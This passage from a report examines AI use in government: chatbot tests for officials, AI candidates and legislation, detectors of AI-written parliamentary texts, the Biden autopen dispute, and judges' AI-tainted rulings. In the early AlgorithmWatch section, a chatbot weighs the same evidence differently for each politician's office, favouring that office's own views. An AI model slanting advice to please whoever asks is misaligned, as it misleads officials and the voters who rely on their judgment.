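Michele Loi and Oliver Marsh ran such tests for AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a preliminary study of officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. AlgorithmWatch is a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland. These governments already make substantial use of chatbots. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its officials, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, before the government began to retire it in favour of commercial products.

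Outsiders rarely learn what officials ask AI. After a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*, the UK released seven questions that its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then refused broader requests as vexatious. Loi and Marsh therefore had to write the kind of prompts they expected officials to use. They followed government guidance to add context, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer.

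In one test, a fictional analyst preparing a hearing in the German parliament asked the chatbot to draft replies to two politicians' offices, which had emailed her for help with their testimony on regulating AI. One was the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other was that of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. With medium confidence in each case, the chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation and Merz's office that it better supported caution about regulation.

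Loi and Marsh attribute the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared that large firms would entrench their power, while Merz's office worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so it may have been responding to the opinions in the emails and not to the names. That would still be a concern for ministers, who usually reveal their opinions when they ask a question.

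In another test, the chatbot rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The stated reason for the lower score was that such a foundation would be unlikely to make this argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from a habitual opponent. An official who pasted in the argument with its source would have no reason to expect the lower score.

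These were small tests, and Loi and Marsh do not claim to know how often such shifts happen. In some cases a similar change made no difference, or the chatbot noted that the prompt asked it to support a particular view. They also do not show that any government has made a worse decision as a result. Their most striking example is the US tariffs of April 2025, which appeared to follow a formula that several chatbots suggest, but they say the link to chatbots cannot be proved.

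The tests do show how a machine can affect a decision without breaking an authorship requirement. If an aide in Merz's office checked every fact in the draft it received, he might find no error, because the slant lies in how the draft weighs the evidence. Merz would testify in good faith, and his voters would rightly hold him responsible for a judgment that came partly from the wording of his own office's email. A human aide can flatter too, but one who had written both replies would at least know that they contradicted each other.

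The problem grows if many officials ask similar chatbots similar questions. Their memos will tend to agree, and a minister may mistake that agreement for a consensus among independent advisers. Schmitz and Bryson worry about losing the variety of outlook among civil servants, and a ministry could lose it this way without dismissing anyone.

Loi and Marsh support advice that officials should try several prompts for each question, and want officials to show how they challenged or accepted the chatbot's answers. They criticise existing guidance for telling officials to review AI output without explaining how to find a bias that fact-checking misses. Under their proposals, human advisers could usefully ask the question from the other side and tell the minister when the answer changes. But no rule requires a minister to employ anyone for this, and officials see saving time as the main benefit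 of these tools.

Such records would also show whether a minister had used a chatbot, which is currently hard to establish. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used any AI chatbot in his capacity as minister.

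## Legislators: AI candidates, AI-written laws and undisclosed AI motions

As with Ms Hale's bill, the law protects a legislator's seat and vote, but few rules govern who writes the text. In 2024 two men ran for office on behalf of AI systems, and since 2023 legislators have brought AI-written text to their chambers, usually without telling anyone.

### Human candidates for AI systems

In 2024, Victor Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, together with VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. He promised that VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, meaning a resident entitled to vote, and that software cannot be one. Local officials accepted Miller as the candidate, under his own name. He received 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, about 3%.

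In the British general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion under the name "AI Steve". An avatar made by his company talked to voters online and collected their views, and he promised to vote in Parliament according to the resulting policies. Endacott was the legal candidate and would have been the MP. He won 179 votes, about 0.3%, far below the 31% support that the IE University poll had found in Britain, although unknown independents rarely do well.

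Either man could legally have kept his promise, but neither would have been bound by it. Endacott could have ignored AI Steve from his first day in the Commons. Miller might also have lost access to VIC, because OpenAI said it had taken action against it under its rules against political campaigning. A company that Cheyenne's voters had not elected could therefore have shut off the mayor's decision-maker.

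In the best-known attempt since then, Japan's Path to Rebirth, a party with no seats in parliament, said in September 2025 that an AI system would become its leader, with a doctoral student, Koki Okumura, as its human assistant. Some sitting politicians use AI more modestly. The Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions. According to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, he had to add safeguards after the site's journalists got some unusual responses from it.

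### The Porto Alegre ordinance

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for the text with a 49-word prompt and submitted the result unchanged, without telling the other 35 councillors. The ordinance took effect on 23 November, and he revealed its origin about a week later.

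Rosário said that the council would not even have voted on the proposal if he had told them earlier. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the case a dangerous precedent, and later said that such drafting would become a trend. The ordinance stayed in force. Its validity depended on a councillor proposing it and the council voting for it, and both had happened.

Rosário kept silent because he expected his colleagues to reject a text based on who had written it, though no rule required them to. At least one legislator therefore believed that legitimacy norms apply to drafting laws as well as voting on them. He may have been wrong about his colleagues. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that earlier that year the U.S. congressman Ted Lieu had openly used ChatGPT to write a resolution. But that resolution only expressed support for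 Congress's attention to AI, so a colleague who objected to its origin had little to lose by letting it pass.

The councillors could judge the ordinance because it was short and about water meters. Longer texts are harder to check, whoever writes them. In Estonia, a drafting mistake let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public had built an AI tool that flagged problems in the draft (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to use AI to look for errors. Legislators can therefore infer little about whether a law will work from the fact that a human wrote it.

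### Counting AI text in Sweden and Britain

Rosário admitted using AI, but most legislators who use it do not, so researchers have to infer it from the writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) presents one detector for Swedish and one for British English.

A detector needs matched examples of human and machine writing. For the human examples, the researchers randomly drew 1,400 parliamentary texts per country, 200 from each year from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots. They had a Google model summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary alone. A politician with a few key points and little time might use a chatbot in much the same way. For the English set, half of the machine examples came from an OpenAI model.

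The detector classifies a text by adding the weights of its words and pairs of neighbouring words to a constant, and it labels the text AI-generated if the total is zero or more. Only words and pairs that occur often enough in the examples have weights. Each weight starts at (*a* − *h*)/(*a* + *h*), where *a* is how often the word or pair occurs in the machine texts and *h* is how often it occurs in the human ones. A word with 30 machine uses and 10 human uses starts at 0.5, and a word that only humans used starts at −1. Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the number of misclassified examples.

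Readers can inspect the sum to see what produced a result. In one machine-written sample, changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which humans prefer, lowered the total from 13.6 to 8.8. Swapping several more words for synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which still indicated AI writing. But a determined author could probably avoid detection. When the researchers asked Google's model to make the text sound more human, it produced versions that scored just below zero, though they were much shorter.

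The detectors correctly classified about 95% of the English and 97% of the Swedish paragraphs that the researchers had held back from training. The researchers then ran them on 13,565 Swedish motions, which are members' proposals to parliament, and 4,209 British texts, all from 2021 to April 2026. The earliest of these also predate ChatGPT, so any detection among them is an error. One count included texts that scored as AI-generated as a whole, and the other included texts with at least one paragraph that did so with high confidence.

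| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 (before ChatGPT) | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Britain, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Britain, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Britain, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 session (before ChatGPT) | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 session | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Sweden, 2024–25 session | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 session, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

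Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* converts the last Swedish figure into around 300 motions in one session. It also reports only one error in the check on texts from 2021, but that result applies only to whole texts. The count of 300 relies on single paragraphs, where the detector wrongly flagged about one in a hundred early Swedish motions. If that rate still holds, some 30 of the 300 are false positives, far too few to explain the rise.

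None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched them all for terms such as "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and "language model" and read every match. They call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of guidelines, though they note that the guidelines aren't binding. Jan Riise, the Swedish Green Party's spokesman on AI, agrees that politicians should say when they use it, according to Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*. He distinguishes between using AI for research, as his party does, and asking it to write a whole proposal.

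### What a detector cannot establish

Under Riise's distinction, it matters a good deal whether a Swedish member asked a chatbot to write a motion or only to polish her own draft. The detector cannot show which happened, because it classifies texts as either human or machine and many are a mixture. It also cannot identify who used the tool. An assistant or party researcher may have written the motion without the member ever opening a chatbot.

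The same problem is more serious for the British texts. These are written statements from Hansard, the official record of Parliament, although Suvanto and colleagues call them motions and LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* calls them speeches. Ministers use these statements to inform Parliament of government business, and their officials usually draft them. The British figures therefore reflect writing by government departments more than writing by ordinary MPs. Another reason the two countries' figures are not comparable, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the detectors may not work equally well in both languages.

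The timing of the rise is also less certain than its direction. The detector's examples of machine writing all came from recent models, so it may have missed text from the chatbots of 2023 and made the later increase look steeper. Its error rate was measured on text written before chatbots existed. People who read AI prose every day may pick up its phrases and trigger the detector without using AI, and nobody can measure how often this happens without knowing who wrote what. The 2026 jump in whole British texts probably amounts to about half a dozen documents, since ministers issue only a few hundred statements in four months.

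### Speeches, and what members admit

Speeches involve members more directly, because members deliver them in person. In September 2026 The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* applied a commercial detector, Pangram, to parliamentary debates. Pangram attributed one in ten words spoken in Britain's debates to AI, up from almost none in 2024. Australian and Canadian MPs' speeches triggered the detector at three times the British rate. Pangram's makers claim one false alarm in 24,000 texts, and the detector flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT.

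Most of the British legislators who appeared to use AI most were surprised and denied using it. One MP, a quarter of whose speeches appeared to be AI-written, said he did not use AI at work, though he joked with his assistant that the assistant's writing sounded like AI. If the assistant used a chatbot without telling him, the MP may have read out AI text in good faith.

Journalists at *De Groene Amsterdammer* and the investigative platform Investico ran the AI detector Pangram on the opening statements that Dutch MPs made in debates. They found that 68 of the 150 members had delivered speeches with AI-generated text, and all 68 acknowledged using AI, according to Anews' *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (2026). The members said they had mainly used it to improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments. The journalists counted only texts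 estimated to be at least half AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with that account unless much of the "improving" amounted to rewriting. Some of the speeches were maiden speeches, in which new members traditionally introduce themselves.

Canadian MPs gave a range of answers about their use of AI when The Economist's figures reached Ottawa. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) quotes the Conservative Sandra Cobena, who believes everybody uses AI and calls it a great research tool. Her colleague Luc Berthold also uses it for research and will keep a really good sentence, but says it lacks the emotion of Quebecers. The Liberal Ben Carr avoids it because he wants to speak in his own voice, though he sees nothing wrong with using it to collect one's thoughts. Another Conservative, Scott Reid, asked AI during question period which rule a heckler was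 breaking so he could report it to the clerk. The MPs were talking to reporters on a day when AI speeches were an embarrassment, so their accounts probably understate how much they use AI for drafting.

The embarrassment has some basis in public opinion. In a British poll for The Economist, voters strongly disapproved of politicians using AI to write, most of all for speeches, which they minded even more than notes of condolence. AI-written policy papers came next. That counts against the thesis, because policy papers are advisers' work, but the same voters were happy for assistants to use AI in their jobs. Few politicians have suffered any consequences from this disapproval so far. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to keep using AI for social media posts after a newspaper exposed the practice.

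Human speechwriters seem safest where politicians have money and attract attention. Speeches by British ministers and party leaders, who have larger and more closely watched writing teams, rarely triggered the detector. *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, neither the prime minister nor his staff use AI to generate what he tells the House. The heavy users among British MPs include many first elected in 2024. One of them, Sarah Hall, says that each half hour saved on a speech goes to her constituents. Other legislators use AI without replacing anyone. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that members there have no paid staff, and she uses chatbots to summarise bills, look up other states' laws and suggest revisions.

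AI-written text also adds to other people's work. The number of written questions to British ministers, which officials must answer, doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). Part of the increase would have happened without AI, because Parliament did not sit for several weeks around the 2024 election. In the Netherlands, the public broadcaster NOS found that MPs had used AI to prepare about a quarter of their written questions.

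### Rules on disclosure and human drafting

*Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) gives preliminary data from a survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments reported using AI. This figure counts parliaments that use AI for any purpose, so it does not show how many legislators write with it. The Italian Senate, for example, uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster (Stokel-Walker).

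Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 agreed that AI adoption was outpacing governance and that use was often informal and undeclared. Several had found that offering members an approved tool worked better than banning the others. One parliament, which depended on a commercial model as Miller had depended on OpenAI, had lost access to it with little warning. The officials also worried that AI was taking over the tasks from which junior staff learn how a parliament works.

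Very few rules address authorship. The IPU's non-binding guidelines advise parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. LBC reports that British parliamentary rules do not ban AI-written speeches. According to the *Parliamentary showcase*, a collection of parliaments' work on AI, the guidance for members at Westminster is only advisory. In the United States, McQue found no regulation that restricts using AI to write laws or requires a human to draft them.

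New transparency rules under the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, too late to cover the motions in the Swedish study. They require organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to say so. Following the logic of an authorship requirement, they exempt text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A Swedish member who reads a chatbot's motion and signs it would seem to qualify for the exemption, although nobody has yet settled how the Act applies to motions.

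Chile's Chamber of Deputies has gone further. Rey's *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026) reports that every institutional document there must carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved. A fully automated document loses its institutional value, so nobody may cite it as an official source, however accurate it is. Of these legislatures, the chamber comes closest to protecting text from automation. It still offers its members an AI assistant for drafting bills, which the IPU's *Bill drafting assistant* (2024) describes. Miguel Landeros, the chamber's secretary general, stated in a presentation that a human validates the results of all its assistants.

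The Chilean rule protects human involvement more than human jobs. One official who checks and amends twenty automated drafts could presumably keep all of them out of the forbidden category, and the chamber would need fewer people to write them. The declaration also relies on honesty. A detector that is accurate on average across thousands of texts can still be wrong about a particular deputy, so a parliament could hardly punish anyone on its evidence alone.

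Rey also describes a proposal from the POPVOX Foundation, an American organisation that works on modernising legislatures. It would permanently reserve voting, signing and authenticating the official record for humans, while AI took a growing part in drafting, depending on the stakes. Legislatures that adopted it would be opening their drafters' work to automation as a matter of policy. Canada's New Democrats are developing their rules on AI in MPs' offices with the union that represents the party's parliamentary staff, which gives those workers a say while the rules are still being written.

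## Signatories: the autopen dispute and what a signature certifies

The POPVOX Foundation would permanently reserve signing for humans, but American presidents have long used the autopen, a machine with a robotic arm that reproduces a person's signature in pen. If a machine can sign and an aide or an AI system can write the text, the signer only has to decide to approve it. Presidents, officials, treaty signatories and judges all work under some version of the rule that the signer must make this decision. The versions differ in how much the signer must do before deciding, and in whether anyone can check.

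### Signing without holding the pen

Under the U.S. Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, whether he could do so by telling a subordinate to apply his signature. The office concluded in its opinion, *Whether the President May Sign a Bill...* (2005), that he could, for example by autopen, as long as he himself had decided to approve the bill.

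The argument rests on an old rule of English law that a person can sign by authorising someone else to write his name. American officials adopted the rule early. In 1824 illness left the Secretary of the Treasury unable to write normally, and Attorney General William Wirt allowed him to use a stamp. Wirt required that the Secretary keep the stamp, that anyone else apply it only in his presence, and that he see well enough to prevent one paper from being swapped for another. Later opinions required the signer's specific authorisation instead of his presence. In 1917 the test was whether the signature was the official's "own conscious and deliberate act".

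The decision stays with the president. In 1855 Attorney General Caleb Cushing called the approval of a bill a personal act that nobody else can perform, like the vote of a Senator or Representative. This puts the president in much the same position as Ms Hale under House Rule III. He may follow a chatbot's advice and have an autopen sign the bill, as long as he makes the decision himself.

Some lawyers disagree. Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen*, quotes an article arguing that it is unconstitutional for a machine or another person to sign a bill outside the president's presence. The objection is weaker for pardons, because the Constitution's pardon clause does not mention a signature. PolitiFact's *Are Biden pardons void because he used an autopen* cites a 1929 Justice Department memo that accepted a facsimile signature on a pardon if an official certified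 that the president had issued it. It also cites a 2024 federal appeals court ruling on a prisoner who claimed that President Trump had commuted his sentence during a phone call. The court held that clemency need not be in writing, but the prisoner lost because he could not show that Trump had made the decision.

### The dispute over President Biden's documents

In March 2025 Trump's allies pointed out that President Biden's signatures looked alike on different documents. Trump then declared Biden's pardons of the committee that had investigated the attack on the Capitol "VOID", claiming that nobody had explained the documents to Biden or obtained his approval. Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025) notes that he offered no evidence for his claim that committee members were themselves probably responsible for the documents. In June he ordered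 an investigation.

Trump had combined two claims. The first, that a mechanical signature is invalid, contradicts his own Justice Department's position. In *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* (Wehner and Spunt, 2026), a senior department official says that the use of an autopen by a sitting president is "established law". The second claim, that aides made decisions for Biden, would invalidate the documents if true. But the autopen would have little to do with it, because an aide who forged Biden's signature by hand would have usurped his power just as much.

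The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee pursued the second claim, questioning fourteen former aides and publishing its findings on 28 October 2025. *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) alleged that senior staff had exercised presidential authority without Biden's direct authorisation, and the majority asked the Justice Department to review all his executive actions. Biden's doctor and two other aides had refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

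The committee's most specific evidence concerned pardons signed on 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day in office, including those for members of his family. The Federalist's *Oversight Committee Urges DOJ to Probe and Void Pardons* (2025) quotes the report's account, in which the decision came out of an undocumented meeting and someone passed it on to an aide of the chief of staff, Jeff Zients. The aide phoned Zients, who authorised the autopen from home without checking with Biden. With Zients's permission, she then sent the approval from his email account. Zients did not know who operated the machine.

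This was a careless way to issue a pardon, but it does not show that Biden hadn't made the decision. Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report, but offer little new information*, found no concrete evidence in the report that aides had enacted anything without Biden's knowledge. The committee never subpoenaed Biden, according to CBS 58's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’*. House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that all fourteen witnesses had described Biden as fully engaged, though those witnesses had worked for him and had reason to defend him. Biden, who had reason to defend himself, told *The New York Times* that he "made every decision" and had granted the final pardons orally.

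With so little direct evidence, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The committee treated every autopen action as void unless a record showed that Biden had made the decision. *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons* (Jacobson, 2025) cites lawyers who put the burden on the government. They said that if it prosecuted someone Biden had pardoned, the Justice Department would have to prove that he had not authorised the pardon, and Biden says that he did. The lawyers' rule seems better for anyone relying on a public document, since a citizen cannot know what records a president's staff kept.

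Better records would have avoided the argument. In 1954, a Justice Department lawyer considering mechanical signatures on the commissions of U.S. marshals advised the president to sign one memorandum listing the people by name and directing staff to apply his signature for each. Such a memorandum would have shown that Biden had approved the family pardons.

### Whether a president must approve every name

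A list solves the problem only if the president has to approve each name on it. *The New York Times* reported that, for the largest groups of prisoners, Biden approved the criteria for clemency and staff worked out who met them. The official who spoke to Wehner and Spunt said the investigation concerned whether Biden had personally approved every name. Dan Kobil, a law professor whom Jacobson quotes, says presidents have not historically signed a pardon for each person in large groups, such as those covered by postwar amnesties.

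The answer determines how much of the work a machine could take over. If approving the criteria is enough, then matching thousands of prisoners to them is preparatory work that an AI system could do. If the president must approve every name, he must be given the full list, which he would probably skim. Neither rule ensures that anyone has thought about a particular prisoner, but approved criteria at least give others a standard for checking the staff's work.

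### The declarations and what followed

On 28 November 2025 Trump declared all documents that Biden had signed by autopen "terminated" (The New York Sun, *Trump Declares All Biden Documents Signed With Autopen To Be Null*, 2025). On 2 December he said the same of pardons and commutations specifically. Two weeks before the first declaration, the Justice Department had posted several of Trump's own pardons with identical signatures (Mustian, Slodysko and Brown, *Trump, who mocked Biden's use of autopen, caught posting identical signatures*, 2025). The department blamed a technical error in uploading them.

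The declarations seem to have changed little for the people Biden pardoned. Earlier in 2025 the Justice Department had concluded that it could not legally block Biden's sentence reductions, and federal prisons released nearly 2,000 people that summer, according to The Washington Times (2025). In early 2026 a source told CBS News that prosecutors in Washington had dropped their criminal investigation because they found no legal basis for it (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). Wehner and Spunt's sources insisted it was still open.

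In July 2026 reporters asked Trump about Biden's pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute. *Trump Says He Will Not Attempt to Overturn Pre-Emptive Fauci Pardon* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Western Journal, reports that he said he respected the pardon power and acknowledged how hard it would be to prove that Biden had not intended the pardon. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of Biden's autopen documents is void.

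### The Morgan cases: considering the evidence

A president may pardon someone without giving a reason, but an official who must base a decision on evidence has a heavier duty, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in a long dispute over the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order limiting what agents at the stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents objected that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on his staff's account.

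In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, but the official who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence.

Wallace then testified that he had dipped into the transcript, some 10,000 pages long, to get the gist. He had taken the agents' written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and had discussed the proposed findings with the staff who wrote them. He described the order as his "own independent reactions" to their findings. When the case returned in 1938, the Court did not require Wallace to have read more, but it struck down the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to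 answer the government's case.

By 1941 the agents' lawyers had questioned Wallace again, this time about a later order. The Court held that he should not have had to face this questioning. Judges do not have to testify about how they reached a judgment, and the Court gave officials the same protection. It later allowed exceptions, chiefly for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

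The 1936 ruling protects the Secretary's role from automation, because the person with the power to decide must weigh the evidence. But it lets others sift that evidence, and the reasons for allowing this do not depend on the sifter being human. Someone challenging a decision could argue that a language model is not a "competent subordinate", or that an official who read only its summary never considered the evidence. The 1941 ruling would make the second argument hard to prove, since the challenger could not ordinarily question the official about what he had read.

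Courts can still intervene when there is open evidence that a proceeding was a sham. In February 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily blocked the transfer of twenty prisoners, whose death sentences Biden had commuted, to the strictest federal prison. He thought the prisoners were likely to prove that officials had settled the outcome in advance (Clarke, *D.C. Judge Blocks Transfer of Biden-Commuted Federal Death Row Prisoners to “Supermax”*), and he called the proceedings "an empty exercise to approve an outcome" already decided (Cato Institute, *Judge Blocks Trump’s Transfer of Former Death Row Prisoners to Supermax*, 2026). In that case the pressure came from above, and Trump had publicly criticised the commutations. An official who simply accepts a recommendation from a clerk or a machine leaves much less evidence of a sham for a court to find.

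### Treaties and full powers

International law regulates who signs a treaty more closely than what the treaty says. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines "full powers" as a document in which a state designates "a person or persons" to represent it, for example to negotiate a treaty or to express its consent to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need the document because their office gives them the authority. If someone without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

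The Convention does not define "person", but other articles plainly assume a human being. A state may contest its consent if another negotiating state corrupted its representative, and consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the representative. An AI system cannot be bribed with money or threatened through its family, but the Convention deals with corruption and coercion by releasing the state from its consent, not by removing humans from the role.

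These provisions apply regardless of who drafted the treaty. A foreign ministry could have an AI system propose the clauses, compare the other side's offers and brief the minister before she signs. It would also bear most of the risk of a mistake, because a state can escape a treaty on grounds of error only in narrow circumstances, and not if its own conduct contributed to the error. A government that overlooked a bad clause its own software had drafted would probably be bound by it. Foreign ministries therefore have a practical reason to keep lawyers who read closely, though no rule requires them to.

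### Two judges and their withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025 two U.S. federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misdescribed precedents. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

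Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation and published their replies in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the draft had gone out before his chambers finished their usual review. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and he called the draft's release a lapse in human oversight.

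The judges answered for the errors, although neither had used the AI himself. The parties could reasonably have taken each ruling to mean that a judge had checked its contents, but in both cases the checking had failed. Like Diella, ChatGPT and Perplexity have no legal personality, so nobody could hold them to account.

Neals replaced a spoken ban on AI in his chambers with a written policy. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, with printed copies of the cited cases attached, so his human staff do more checking than before. But he set this rule for his own chambers, and a successor could drop it or give the second check to software. The office that administers the federal courts had meanwhile issued interim guidance that warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI but permits its use for other work. This division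 is close to the one in the 2005 autopen opinion.

### Whether signers defer more to machines

All these arrangements assume that the signer will sometimes say no. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people are less likely to reject advice when it comes from an algorithm. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants read a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

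People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a human or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert.

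These results weaken one argument for keeping human advisers. If a minister rubber-stamps a human expert's memo as readily as a machine's, replacing the expert with a machine does not make the minister less independent. But the experiments compared two sources of advice and did not measure whether either received enough scrutiny. Participants also saw the conflicting evidence, which a busy minister may not.

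Other studies find that deference depends on the person and the advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not increase their trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short training course might therefore make officials more deferential.

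Those systems gave a score, a label or a simple recommendation. A language model can also give reasons, and a signer may find a fluent argument harder to reject than a number. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which doctors in Pakistan received diagnostic advice from a chatbot, some of it containing deliberate errors. Doctors who received the faulty advice scored more than ten percentage points lower than those who received sound advice, even though all of them had been trained to use AI critically. The trial had only a few dozen participants and no group that received the same errors from a human colleague, so it cannot show whether the doctors were more credulous because the advice came from a machine.

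## Parliamentary assistants: a French study of twenty tasks

Ms Hale's hypothetical assistant had ten tasks of equal weight, eight of which AI could do. In April 2026 the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a French social-democratic think tank, published a similar calculation based on real jobs. It worked with the Agora des collaborateurs, a body for parliamentary staff that runs a website where French legislators advertise for assistants.

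Parliamentary assistants are advisers. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, employ about three assistants each on average and decide what they do. If the thesis about deciders and advisers is right, little except a deputy's preference prevents the automation of an assistant's work.

### From job advertisements to ratings

*Une feuille de route pour intégrer l'IA au travail parlementaire* (Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny and colleagues, 2026) analyses 239 job advertisements from October 2023 to December 2025, nearly all for posts in the Assembly, the Senate and the European Parliament. It sorts the duties into twenty types of task and counts 1,629 mentions. One advertisement could mention the same type several times, so preparing and following parliamentary work came up 221 times in 118 advertisements.

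They then asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 how far AI could automate each task. The model used a scale adapted from one that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At 40% the computer suggests an alternative, and at 50% it carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At 70% it acts first and must then inform the human.

The scale measures how much control people give up, but the researchers also read the percentages as the share of a task that AI could take over. The two are different, since a chatbot that drafted every reply to voters for an assistant to approve would do nearly all the writing but score only 50%.

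Finally, a panel of five people revised the ratings in two rounds of discussion. Four of them wrote the study, of whom two were former parliamentary assistants and two were digital consultants. The fifth, Cyril Demoures, is a local government administrator who has studied how AI affects municipal jobs. The table gives ten of the twenty tasks.

| Task | Mentions | Model's rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
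| Monitoring news and online media | 51 | 80% | 80% |
| Researching a subject and writing a note | 20 | 50% | 70% |
| Handling letters, emails and calls | 131 | 70% | 70% |
| Managing the diary | 130 | 70% | 70% |
| Creating newsletters, videos and press releases | 220 | 70% | 50% |
| Writing speeches and other spoken material | 49 | 50% | 50% |
| Drafting amendments and bills | 70 | 40% | 40% |
| Organising events and trips | 130 | 50% | 30% |
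| Preparing and following committee and chamber work | 221 | 40% | 30% |
| Building a network of contacts | 49 | 40% | 20% |

### Why the panel changed the ratings

The panel raised one rating and lowered six. It raised the rating for research notes because AI can analyse the sources and do most of the synthesis, leaving the assistant to check that the note is reliable and complete and to add a political reading. This may underestimate the work of checking, since omissions are hard to find.

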